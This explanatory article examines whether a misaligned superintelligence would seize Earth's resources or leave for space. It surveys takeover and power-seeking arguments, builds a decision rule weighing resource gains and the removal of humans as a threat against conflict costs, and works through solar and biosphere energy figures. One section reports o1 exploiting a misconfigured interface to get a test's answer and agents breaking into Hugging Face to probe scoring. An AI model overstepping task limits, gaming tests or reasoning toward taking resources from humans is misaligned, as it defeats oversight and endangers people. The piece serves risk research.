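# Would a misaligned superintelligence seize Earth's resources when it could expand into space?

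## What is the question, and what would the AI have to weigh?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every kind of thinking and planning. Nobody has built one, but people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for years about what it would do with Earth's resources if its goals had no place for people. Earth would hold only a minute part of the matter and energy it could eventually reach, and it could leave, because machines need neither air nor a mild climate. Researchers disagree about whether that would protect the humans who stay behind.

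The physicist Frank Tipler predicted in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back", because they would have a whole universe to expand into, while humans need a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet. He compared Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated before almost all of them left. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), the deep learning pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber similarly observed in a keynote speech that most resources are in space and that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

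Others reply that the AI need not choose between Earth and space. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it "can just harvest both" the Sun and Earth's living matter. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky compared sunlight to money in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, but that doesn't mean he will give a stranger $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune as the sunlight that reaches Earth is of the Sun's output.

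Both sides accept the astronomy, so more astronomy will not settle the matter.

### The terms of the argument

An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers and humanity want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a loose definition would include an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument about Earth requires far worse misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, considers AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions, and by takeover he means that such AIs seize effectively all power from humans.

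An indifferent AI is a misaligned AI that gives human survival no weight, for or against. The economist Henry Thompson bases his model on this assumption in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In his example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips needs zinc, which humans own, and gives human welfare no weight. Such an AI isn't hostile to humans, but, in a line of Yudkowsky's that Soares quotes, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

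Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation for why an AI that cares about paperclips, or about the digits of pi, would want land and sunlight. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its standard form and listed five of these means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Saying that an AI "wants" something here does not imply that it has feelings. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and he holds that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows AIs would pursue it to the point of catastrophe.

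A Dyson swarm is a vast number of collectors around a star that capture most of its light. A complete swarm around the Sun would leave Earth dark, and Soares observes that the biosphere would then freeze even if no machine ever landed on Earth. "Taking Earth" therefore includes digging it up, cutting off its sunlight, or wrecking its climate with waste heat and industry.

Reachable resources are all the matter and energy that an expansion starting from Earth could ever get to. The total is finite. Bostrom describes a sphere of machinery that grows at some fraction of the speed of light until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything further out beyond reach. The total also shrinks over time. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) notes that matter keeps slipping across the cosmic horizon, the distance past which nothing sent from here can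 ever arrive. The delay cost is the share of reachable resources permanently lost by starting the expansion later.

### How the debate developed

The resource argument predates modern language models. In a March 2008 talk (transcribed in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), Steve Omohundro claimed that even a chess-playing robot, if powerful enough, would seek space, time, free energy and matter, and would not particularly care whom it hurt in getting them. Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in 2012 and extended it to the cosmos. In an early economic treatment, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Joshua Gans objected that such stories assume the AI can take things from others, when a new AI would begin without that power and would have to use resources to get it. Soares's 2023 post brought the question of Earth versus space into focus, largely because of a long reply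 from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano asked for quantities. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and concluded that very slight preferences about humans could decide the outcome. Soares answered that he had meant to discuss only an AI that was utterly indifferent. Yudkowsky aimed his 2024 essay at advocates of rapid AI development who said that the solar system was big enough for everyone. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement that restates the resource argument under the title *Instrumental Convergence*. Greenblatt wrote his notes partly with the discussion of that book in mind, and put the chance of literal human extinction, given a takeover, at around 25%. Later that year Thompson remarked that economists had written little about the subject,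 and asked when a misaligned superintelligence would do better to trade with humans than to steal from them.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Space is vastly larger than Earth. That fact can be used in three different comparisons, but it settles only the one an expanding AI is least likely to face.

The technology that makes space attractive to an AI also makes it unlikely that the AI would have to choose between Earth and the rest of the universe. If it did have to choose, it would take the rest of the universe, and Tipler would be right. But Bostrom expects expansion to use von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. The AI would need to build and launch only one working probe to gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, so expansion would use up very little of what it needs for dealing with Earth. A fight on Earth might still put the expansion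 at risk, and the AI would have to count that against fighting, but the size of space would not by itself stop it from taking both.

Soares assumes that the AI will take everything else in any case and has to decide whether to take Earth as well. His test is whether the biosphere contains more energy than the AI would spend extracting it. The Sun's output is not part of that test. Yudkowsky instead considers a hole in the Dyson shell, left open so that light can reach Earth. Leaving the hole would give the AI slightly less energy for everything else it is doing, and the enormous size of the rest of the shell gives it no reason to accept that loss.

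Timing also matters, because an expansion that starts from Earth has to build its first factories, power plants and launch sites somewhere, and the nearest materials are on Earth. The literature calls this rapid growth by AIs, on Earth and later beyond it, industrial expansion. Christiano considers the by-products of fast industry, and the damage they would do to Earth's climate, a more plausible and more important danger than the Dyson sphere. Greenblatt mentions boiling oceans. Earth could be negligible as a stock of material and still matter a good deal at the start, because working around eight billion people and their habitat slows the expansion. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, which he regards as a minuscule loss of resources.

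An AI that expands anyway faces the last two comparisons, which both concern how much Earth would add to what the AI can get elsewhere. The size of space is not enough to support Tipler's conclusion that AIs would spare Earth. In his essay, he expects them to colonize the Moon and Mars or "perhaps, take the planets apart", so distance and abundance do not stop them from dismantling a world. His conclusion also depends largely on a claim about their goals, because he expects AIs to be "born" with a non-violent scientific attitude.

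### The decision rule

The considerations on each side fit into one inequality, which shows whether an AI would gain by using force. It assumes the AI will expand into space whatever happens on Earth. The inequality has four quantities, each measured as a share of everything the AI could ever obtain, which is set to 1.

- G is the material and time the AI gains by taking Earth. Seen from the other direction it is the cost of sparing, or what the AI gives up by leaving humans alive and their habitat usable. It includes the delay cost.
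- T is the value of removing humans as a threat. Humans might attack the AI's machines, or they might build a second superintelligence, with which the first would have to divide the universe or which might destroy it.
- C is the conflict cost, meaning what a fight with humans would cost the AI, including the chance that it loses.
- K is any value the AI has reason to place on humans. It might have a slight preference for their survival, find them useful to trade with, or expect payment from someone else who cares about them.

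If the AI leaves humans alone, it forgoes G, bears a risk worth T and keeps K, which gives it 1 − G − T + K. If it takes Earth by force, it pays C and ends up with 1 − C. Force is the better option when 1 − C is greater than 1 − G − T + K, and that simplifies to

G + T > C + K.

Shares of reachable resources are a better unit than money here, because prices depend on a human economy that might not survive the events in question. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence has only three constraints in the long run: available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Shares also put risks and materials on the same scale. Suppose, for illustration, that G is one billionth. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything in a fight would then be an expected loss of a thousand times what Earth is worth to the AI. A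 one-in-a-million chance that humans, left alone, build a rival that takes half the universe would be an expected loss of five hundred times G, which would count in favour of force.

These terms make the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano easier to follow. If T, C and K are all zero, any G above zero favours force. This is the point about Arnault and the $77, and it is correct for a perfectly indifferent AI that risks nothing. Christiano does not dispute that, but he does dispute setting K to zero. If G is a billionth or less, a K only slightly larger than G reverses the answer, and he doubts that anyone can be confident an AI would lack even so small a preference. The size of space therefore does affect the outcome, though not in the way Tipler supposed. It makes G tiny, so the answer depends on the other three terms.

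An indifferent AI does not necessarily have a K of zero. It would not value human survival for its own sake, but it might value what humans could produce, or what a third party might offer in exchange for keeping them alive. A commenter on Soares's post raised this objection to his argument. K can also be negative. Greenblatt allows for an AI that actively wants people dead, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training, though he thinks this fairly unlikely.

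The rule describes a choice at one moment, but its terms change as the AI grows. An AI that runs on computers its developers can switch off has much to fear from humans and much to lose by attacking them, so T and C are both large. For an AI with its own factories and defences, both may shrink almost to nothing. For an AI that is racing another, G could also be far more than a billionth. Christiano notes that a few days' head start hardly affects what AIs as a whole can reach, yet it could greatly increase one competitor's share.

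An AI would also have options besides peace and seizure. It might ruin the planet's surface but keep people alive in a shelter, which Greenblatt expects would require it to give up less than preserving Earth would, or it might strike a bargain before any fighting began. The inequality compares force with leaving humans and their habitat alone. A way of keeping people alive that required the AI to give up less would have its own, smaller G.

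It also assumes that the AI always has a use for more resources. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), doubts this. He suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could settle at a "bliss point", after which more water, energy or land would be of no use to it. For such an AI, the material part of G would be zero and the size of the universe would not matter.

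## Would a misaligned superintelligence want ever more resources?

The decision rule measures everything as a share of reachable resources. Shares are a fair measure of what an AI gains only if twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, which isn't true of an AI with Noah Smith's bliss point. How much the AI values more resources depends on its goals, which economists and AI researchers usually describe with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the AI prefers. When the AI is unsure what an action will lead to, it averages the numbers, weighted by probability, and picks the action with the highest average. What Earth and the stars are worth to it therefore depends on how the number rises as it gets more resources.

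### Four kinds of goal

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and the trillionth counts as much as the first. Its utility rises in proportion to its resources, so Earth keeps its full value, G, however many stars the AI already has. Such an AI would expand as far as physics allows and would take Earth as well, unless the losses from conflict or some reason to value humans outweighed the gain. It would also be risk-neutral, so humans would have to offer it a large share of resources to keep it from trying to take over. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AIs easier to bargain with, calculates that if the AI puts its chance of taking over the universe at 50%, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe.

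Other goals can be satisfied. An AI that could do everything it wanted with the output of one nuclear power plant would have no use for the stars and very little use for most of Earth. If it wanted a whole galaxy, Earth would add next to nothing to the final total, but the AI would still start here. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The most straightforward way to reach even a few other solar systems is to use up Earth's resources first, and an AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to look for a gentler way. Even an AI that needed very little might fear that humans would build a rival, so T does not disappear along with the material part of G.

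Some goals give less weight to results that arrive later. Researchers usually represent this with a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and multiply the value of a result t steps away by γ^t. At a discount rate of 10% a year, something that arrives in a century counts for less than a ten-thousandth of the same thing today. Something that arrives in a thousand years counts for less than 10^-41, so galaxies millions of light years away have almost no value to such an AI. Because Earth is close, steep discounting makes it a larger part of what the AI cares about, and gives the AI a reason to prefer fast industry even if it pollutes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out the extreme case in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, where an agent with γ = 0 chooses the largest reward in the next step. It would not stockpile anything for later, but it would also have no reason to keep the planet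 habitable. A very impatient AI would not try to reach other stars, which is close to the opposite of what Tipler predicted.

A risk-averse AI always prefers more to less, but each addition is worth less to it than the one before. Forethought recommends a particular version called constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. The function never goes above 1, even for an AI that owns the universe. In Forethought's example α is 0.01, and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans would pay what they promised if it cooperated. Rebellion is then worth about 0.5, and cooperation for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperation comes out ahead once x reaches about $394, which Forethought converts to a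 wage of roughly 10 cents a day. With α ten thousand times smaller the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which is still far less than half the universe.

No payment is enough if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to get paid. Forethought accepts that the proposal would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to succeed. Such an AI would gain very little from Earth, since its utility would already be close to the maximum, but it would still gain something. Because it is risk-averse, it would not gamble for Earth or for the stars, but it would take both if it could do so safely.

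### Is one unsatisfied goal enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence could ever be satisfied. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody stockpiles oxygen canisters endlessly. Most people would, however, keep improving the world for a long time if they kept finding easy ways to do it. Someone with both preferences would still want more after getting enough oxygen. Similarly, an AI with hundreds of goals would always want more resources if even one of those goals could always use them.

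They describe two other ways in which a modest goal could become an endless one. The AI might never be certain that it had succeeded, and it might want to protect what it had achieved forever. In their example, an AI that only wants to paint one car red could use extra energy to make sure that the car is red, and then to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Gans reports an older version from Bostrom, in which an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips keeps building better equipment to count them.

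The addition is correct, but it shows only that the AI would want more, not how much it would give up to get it. Suppose the AI is already 99.9999999% sure that the car is red. Complete certainty could add no more than a billionth of the goal's value, and even a one-in-a-million chance of losing the car in a war with humans would outweigh that. A desire this weak would lead the AI to seize Earth's resources only if it had to give up practically nothing to do so. Permanent defence is a stronger motive, because everything the AI has is at stake. But an AI worried about distant aliens needs a great deal of matter, and Earth is a tiny part of what is available.

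Having many goals can also restrain an agent. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. This gives some reason to doubt that AIs will be indifferent. Having many goals would not restrain an AI that was indifferent, because none of those goals would weigh against taking Earth.

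Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want to sell AIs that can cure cancer, and Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing AI could cure it. He also argues that a utility function covering the whole world is simpler than one with an extra part that limits it in space, time and effort, so training is more likely to produce the unlimited kind.

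Commercial pressure clearly favours AIs that don't give up on hard tasks. It's less clear that this pressure favours AIs that keep acquiring resources after the task is done, and customers would have good reason to complain about one that did. Yudkowsky expects persistence on tasks to turn into ambition on a cosmic scale as AIs become more capable. This prediction about how training generalises may be right, but it doesn't follow from what developers want to sell.

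### Could an AI choose to be content?

Economists commonly assume that, whatever people have, some small change would leave them better off. Noah Smith's contented AI, which rewrites its own goals, is an exception. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, he sees humans moving in the same direction, since consumption of goods has levelled off and spending has shifted to services as societies have become richer. He suggests deliberately letting fairly smart AIs rewrite their goals, so that each could turn into a "harmless stoner". But in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he says he knows of no law of the universe that proves a superintelligence won't kill everyone.

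*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the standard reply, which is that an agent has to judge any change to its utility function by the function it has now. A paperclip AI would predict that a contented version of itself would make fewer paperclips, so it would refuse the change. Smith's AI changes itself in order to be satisfied, which isn't the paperclip AI's goal.

His argument works better for an AI whose goal is already about its own internal state, such as a high reading on its reward signal. Such an AI would have good reason to take the shortcut. It might then want to make sure that nobody switched it off, which brings back the problem of permanent defence, with humans as the nearest threat. Its developers would also notice that it had stopped working. If Yudkowsky is right about the AI in the woods, they would replace a blissful AI too, and keep replacing its successors until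 one didn't choose bliss.

The human evidence doesn't help Smith much. People in rich countries did not rewrite their desires, and consumption that has plateaued at a high level still takes up a lot of land. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm, because humans also want wood and farmland.

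The reply to Smith depends on the AI consistently maximising a fixed utility function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the same assumption but doubts the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must fit it. An AI with less consistent or stable goals might become content with what it has, but Smith gives no particular reason to expect this rather than that it would come to want more.

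### What mathematicians have proved

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different goals would want resources, and later researchers tried to prove it. The part that is easy to prove concerns options. If a set of options B includes everything in a set A, then

best value in B ≥ best value in A,

because the agent can always ignore the additions. This holds for every utility function, including those of satiable and risk-averse agents.

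Tarsney turns this into a result about power, which he defines as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. If one position offers every option that another does and some extra ones, this agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more options. It is almost certain to do so if the extra options widen the range in every direction, as more money, energy or computing power might.

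In this comparison the agent gives up nothing. But taking Earth by force would use up time and machines, might end in defeat and would rule out any later trade with the people who lived there. Tarsney acknowledges that most choices involve such trade-offs, and that real agents will rarely if ever face a choice that meets his condition. He thinks the results are more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence might be one of them, so the trade-offs are only partly reassuring.

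Turner and colleagues proved something similar for simplified worlds with a finite number of states and moves between them. They start with any assignment of rewards to the states, shuffle the rewards in every possible way, and ask what the best behaviour is in most of the shuffled versions. In a world that works like the video game Pac-Man, the best behaviour is usually to avoid dying straight away, because a dead player can reach only one state and a living player can reach thousands. The proof therefore supports a tendency to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and they limit the conjecture to agents that value future rewards almost as much as immediate ones. They do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power would disempower others.

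Thorstad objects that this method depends on how one counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either most AIs would count sheep, which would make the danger easy to fix, or a sophisticated AI would see that all the states in Dreamland are worth about the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do. Thorstad is right about the counting, but an AI can turn matter and energy, unlike Dreamland's sheep, into almost anything it values. The informal argument that an AI would want resources depends on that fact and doesn't need the theorem.

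### Could it trust the agents it created?

Yudkowsky gives another reason to think that an easygoing AI would not stay that way. An AI that wants to do a job with as little effort as possible might find it easiest to build a tireless successor, or to rewrite its own code to make itself tireless. Gans's model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* leads to the opposite conclusion, because an AI that builds a more powerful agent takes the same risk as the humans who built it.

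The model is set in a "jungle" economy, where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker agent owns. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything. A new paperclip AI has to use resources to become stronger, but as long as each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up, the AI continues until it is the strongest agent.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. If the paperclip AI switched on such a helper, it would make no paperclips, because the helper would become stronger than the paperclip AI and put every available resource, including the paperclip AI's, into gaining still more power. The paperclip AI can make some paperclips without the helper, so it leaves the helper switched off. It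 does switch on research AIs, which cannot take its resources, and it gets everything else through voluntary trade. Humans end up no worse off than before.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could avoid the problem by giving its helper the goal of handing over whatever it seized. He argues that this would fail because the helper could never be completely sure that its job was finished, so it would keep itself running and accumulating power. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same doubt to argue that AIs are insatiable, but here it gives the paperclip AI a reason to hold back.

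Gans has no such answer for an AI that improves itself directly and keeps its original goals. He says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible, and that if it is, the AI may again take everything. An AI could perhaps also run copies of itself, which would share its goal and so lack the conflict of interest the model depends on. The model also doesn't rule out a human switching on a power-seeking AI directly. Gans and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether an AI could reliably pass its goals on to something more capable than itself. If humans will find this extremely hard, early misaligned AIs may find it hard too and hesitate to build more capable AIs, but a superintelligence that solved the problem would no longer have that reason to hesitate.

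### What present systems show

In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky used OpenAI's o1 as an example of an AI that "goes hard". OpenAI was testing how well o1 could break into computers, but the software it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test. It used the interface to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the answer. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

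In both cases AIs went beyond the limits people had intended for a task, which is a serious problem in itself. But their behaviour was tied to a particular test, and neither case shows what an AI does when it already has enough for its purposes and could easily get more. They are therefore very weak evidence about whether an AI would acquire resources without limit. The reassuring evidence is just as weak. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give tumours to everyone alive to cure cancer faster, and it said no, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do.

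Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training can change an AI's attitude to resources. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, they wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, based on the utility function that Forethought recommends, with α at 0.01. They then trained four fairly small models, two Gemma and two Qwen, to behave as if the description were always part of their instructions. The training used open-ended situations and left out the multiple-choice gambles that made up the main test.

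All four models could play the character when given its description. After training, the Gemma models did almost as well without the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the test's own format. On Gemma, the methods that used the test's own format did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, and turned down good bets on every question that checked whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All of these choices involved imaginary payoffs, and the models had no ability to seize real resources.

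As a side effect, the training also made all four models more likely to say they preferred immediate rewards. If the same thing happened in a far more powerful AI, the training that made it less willing to gamble on expanding into space might also make it more interested in resources it could get quickly, and the nearest of those are on Earth.

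## How much would Earth add to what the Sun and other stars offer?

If an AI can always use more resources and risks nothing by taking Earth, Earth's value to the AI is whatever it adds to the AI's total resources. Sunlight is the easiest part of that addition to measure.

The Sun shines almost equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of that light with an area of πR², so its share is

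πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

Earth's radius R is about 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky got the same figure from an OpenAI model and checked its order of magnitude by hand. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. According to *Life's Energy and Information*, that is roughly 20 times the power of the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested, during the hundred-millionth of a second that its explosion lasted. Earth receives roughly 1.7 × 10^17 watts of the Sun's output.

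A Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 850,000 kilometres wide, far wider than Earth, to leave Earth in full daylight, because sunlight reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disc. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, but a second layer of collectors further out could catch it. The AI would then lose close to 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, the share that reaches Earth, plus the effort of building the second layer.

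Keeping humans alive takes far less energy than keeping Earth sunlit, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive with as little energy as possible would not keep the planet as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth and two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes much more. *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* estimates that humans take about 30,000 gigawatts of plant growth for their own use, before counting fossil fuels. That is still less than a five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

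### Earth's share of the matter

Earth's share of the available matter depends on which other matter the AI can use.

| Compared with | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| The Sun's light | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| The Sun's mass | 3 × 10^-6 |
| The mass of all eight planets | 2.2 × 10^-3 |
| The mass of the four rocky planets | 0.5 |
| The light of 100 billion stars like the Sun | 4.5 × 10^-21 |
| The mass of 100 billion stars like the Sun | 3 × 10^-17 |

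Jupiter and Saturn hold most of the planets' mass, but they consist largely of hydrogen and helium. An AI that wanted iron and silicon close to the Sun would look first at Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, and Earth makes up about half of their combined mass. The imagined objector in *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that the AI could mine asteroids, but the whole asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass. Machines could, however, lift material off an asteroid with very little energy.

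Earth makes up half of the nearby rock and metal, but an AI could build a Dyson swarm without it. When a commenter on Soares's post doubted that the solar system had enough material for one, another replied that the inner planets other than Earth would be enough. Mercury, Venus and Mars together weigh almost as much as Earth, and would provide about 140 kilograms for every square metre of a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A square metre of ordinary rooftop solar panel weighs about a tenth of that.

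If the AI could also take the Sun apart and use its matter, Earth would add about three millionths to that mass. This is more than 6,000 times Earth's share of the sunlight, so anyone who quotes a single figure for Earth's importance should say whether it refers to light or mass.

Both shares are far smaller when other stars are included. If the Milky Way is treated as roughly a hundred billion Suns, Earth would add about three parts in a hundred million billion to their mass. Each further galaxy the AI reached would make Earth's share smaller still.

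### The energy in living things

Soares also argues that the AI would burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls that each square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day, but says he hasn't done the calculation for years.

Drawing on hundreds of studies, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimate in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, uncertain by a factor of 1.7, with about 470 billion tonnes of it on land. In *Human domination of the biosphere*, Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015) describe Earth as a chemical battery that photosynthesis charged slowly and humans are draining quickly. Reporting on their work, AlterNet (2015) equated 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in living matter with about 35 zettajoules (3.5 × 10^22 joules), or 35 megajoules per kilogram of carbon.

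At that rate, life on land holds about 110 megajoules per square metre. The ground receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight per square metre per day, averaged over nights, seasons and clouds, so life on land holds about seven days' worth of sunlight. Soares's figure of ten is a little high but reasonable for land. Including the oceans and the microbes deep underground lowers the average for the whole planet to about two and a half days. Soares also uses sunlight on the ground for his comparison, but a panel in space that always faced the Sun would collect about 118 megajoules per square metre per day. That is slightly more than the AI would get by burning everything living on an average square metre of land.

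All the living matter on Earth holds about 19 zettajoules of chemical energy. Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in 31 hours, and the Sun emits it in about a twenty-thousandth of a second. Human bodies contain about one part in 9,000 of the carbon in living things, and burning them would release as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight in 12 seconds. The atoms in human bodies are a very small part of the reason to take Earth, though Yudkowsky is right that an AI could use them.

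The biosphere would be more valuable to an AI that had just begun its industrial expansion. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20,000 gigawatts, so the biosphere's 19 zettajoules would last it about 30 years. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the biosphere took a long time to store this energy and the AI could burn it only once. Another answered that the AI might as well burn it and then put solar panels on top. That is correct for an indifferent AI, though the extra fuel would stop mattering once the AI had many collectors in space.

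### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky got the $77 in his comparison by multiplying Bernard Arnault's $170 billion by Earth's share of the Sun's light. If Arnault spends $77 on a cookie, he does so because he wants the cookie, and his wealth has very little to do with it. Giving money away at random wouldn't help any particular cause much either, because he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on.

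Similarly, a gap in a Dyson swarm that pointed at Earth would be no advantage to an AI that wanted nothing there. The argument refutes the claim that abundance alone protects humans. To conclude that humans will keep their sunlight because the solar system is large, one must also assume something about the AI's goals or about what it would lose by taking the sunlight.

Readers objected to the use of Arnault as the example. One commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* pointed out that he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another put the total at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, not to whoever asks. With that reply the argument still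 holds, but Arnault is an awkward example of an agent that doesn't care, because he does care about some other people.

Other commenters thought that asking an AI to spare Earth was different from asking Arnault for $77, because humans would be asking to keep something they already have, and there is only one Earth to ask for, whereas Arnault couldn't give $77 to everyone. One reply imagined a future GPT-100 refusing because GPT-99, GPT-98 and all its other predecessors would then want an Earth too. Humans do differ from most possible claimants, because they already exist and built the first AIs, but this matters only to an AI that sees it as a reason to spare them. People respect ownership partly because they think theft is wrong and partly because they fear punishment. An indifferent AI would lack the first motive, and the second should be counted among its expected losses from a conflict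 with humans.

The argument leaves open whether a misaligned AI would be indifferent to humans, whether humans could make a seizure risky, and whether they could pay for their sunlight. Yudkowsky says he is refuting one bad argument among several, although his title states the conclusion without conditions. He and Soares do believe that stronger claim. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" and expect the AI to consume Earth for resources. To support that forecast, they need a separate argument that training won't produce an AI that cares about humans, because the comparison with Arnault doesn't show this.

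### Why the same tiny share leads to opposite conclusions

Christiano guesses, without a calculation, that an AI would gain a billionth to a trillionth by killing humans. To show how little this is, he equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with $100 a year for the whole world. On the same scale, a billionth would be $100,000 a year.

The upper end of the estimate is close to Earth's share of the Sun's light. For an AI that settled the whole galaxy, however, even a trillionth would be about 30,000 times Earth's share of the galaxy's mass. The estimate therefore makes more sense if it mostly reflects how much working around humans would delay an AI. Christiano calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error compared with that delay.

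Yudkowsky and Soares assume only that Earth adds more than zero to the available resources, so another hundred billion stars would not affect their argument. More stars strengthen Christiano's argument, because the gain from taking Earth is then relatively smaller and the AI's other reasons for acting can more easily outweigh it. Those other reasons could also be bad for humans. Christiano lists AIs that dislike people, or that particularly want to turn Earth into a giant data centre, among the more likely causes of mass death. One commenter complained to Soares that predictions of this kind depend on rounding errors in how a future civilisation divides its resources.

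Yudkowsky goes further and asks why the solar system would need to be large even if the AI did care about humans, since a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth would keep everyone's body running. But the size of the solar system could decide whether humans survive if the AI cared about them only slightly. Suppose it would devote up to a millionth of whatever it had to keeping humans alive. If it had only Earth's sunlight, it would refuse, because running human bodies would take about five millionths of that sunlight. If it had the Sun's whole output, it could leave Earth all the sunlight that reaches it and use less than a thousandth of what it was willing to devote.

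The result changes if the AI values human survival at a fixed amount instead of a fixed share. Suppose every paperclip counts equally and human survival is worth a particular number of paperclips to the AI. The AI would compare that number with how many paperclips it could make out of Earth. A larger universe would shrink G and K by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect the decision. Yudkowsky would then be right that the size of space is irrelevant, even though the AI cares about humans. Christiano assumes something closer to a fixed share, since he reasons from the fraction of their resources that human societies would spend on goals such as preserving the environment.

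## What does it cost to reach other stars, and what does waiting cost?

Christiano's estimate makes most sense as a guess about lost time. To check it, we need to know how much of the universe an AI could reach and how quickly that amount shrinks while the AI waits. How much it could reach depends on how fast its probes travel, and fast probes take a lot of energy to launch.

### Launching one probe

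A launcher that brings a mass m to a speed v has to supply at least the kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²),

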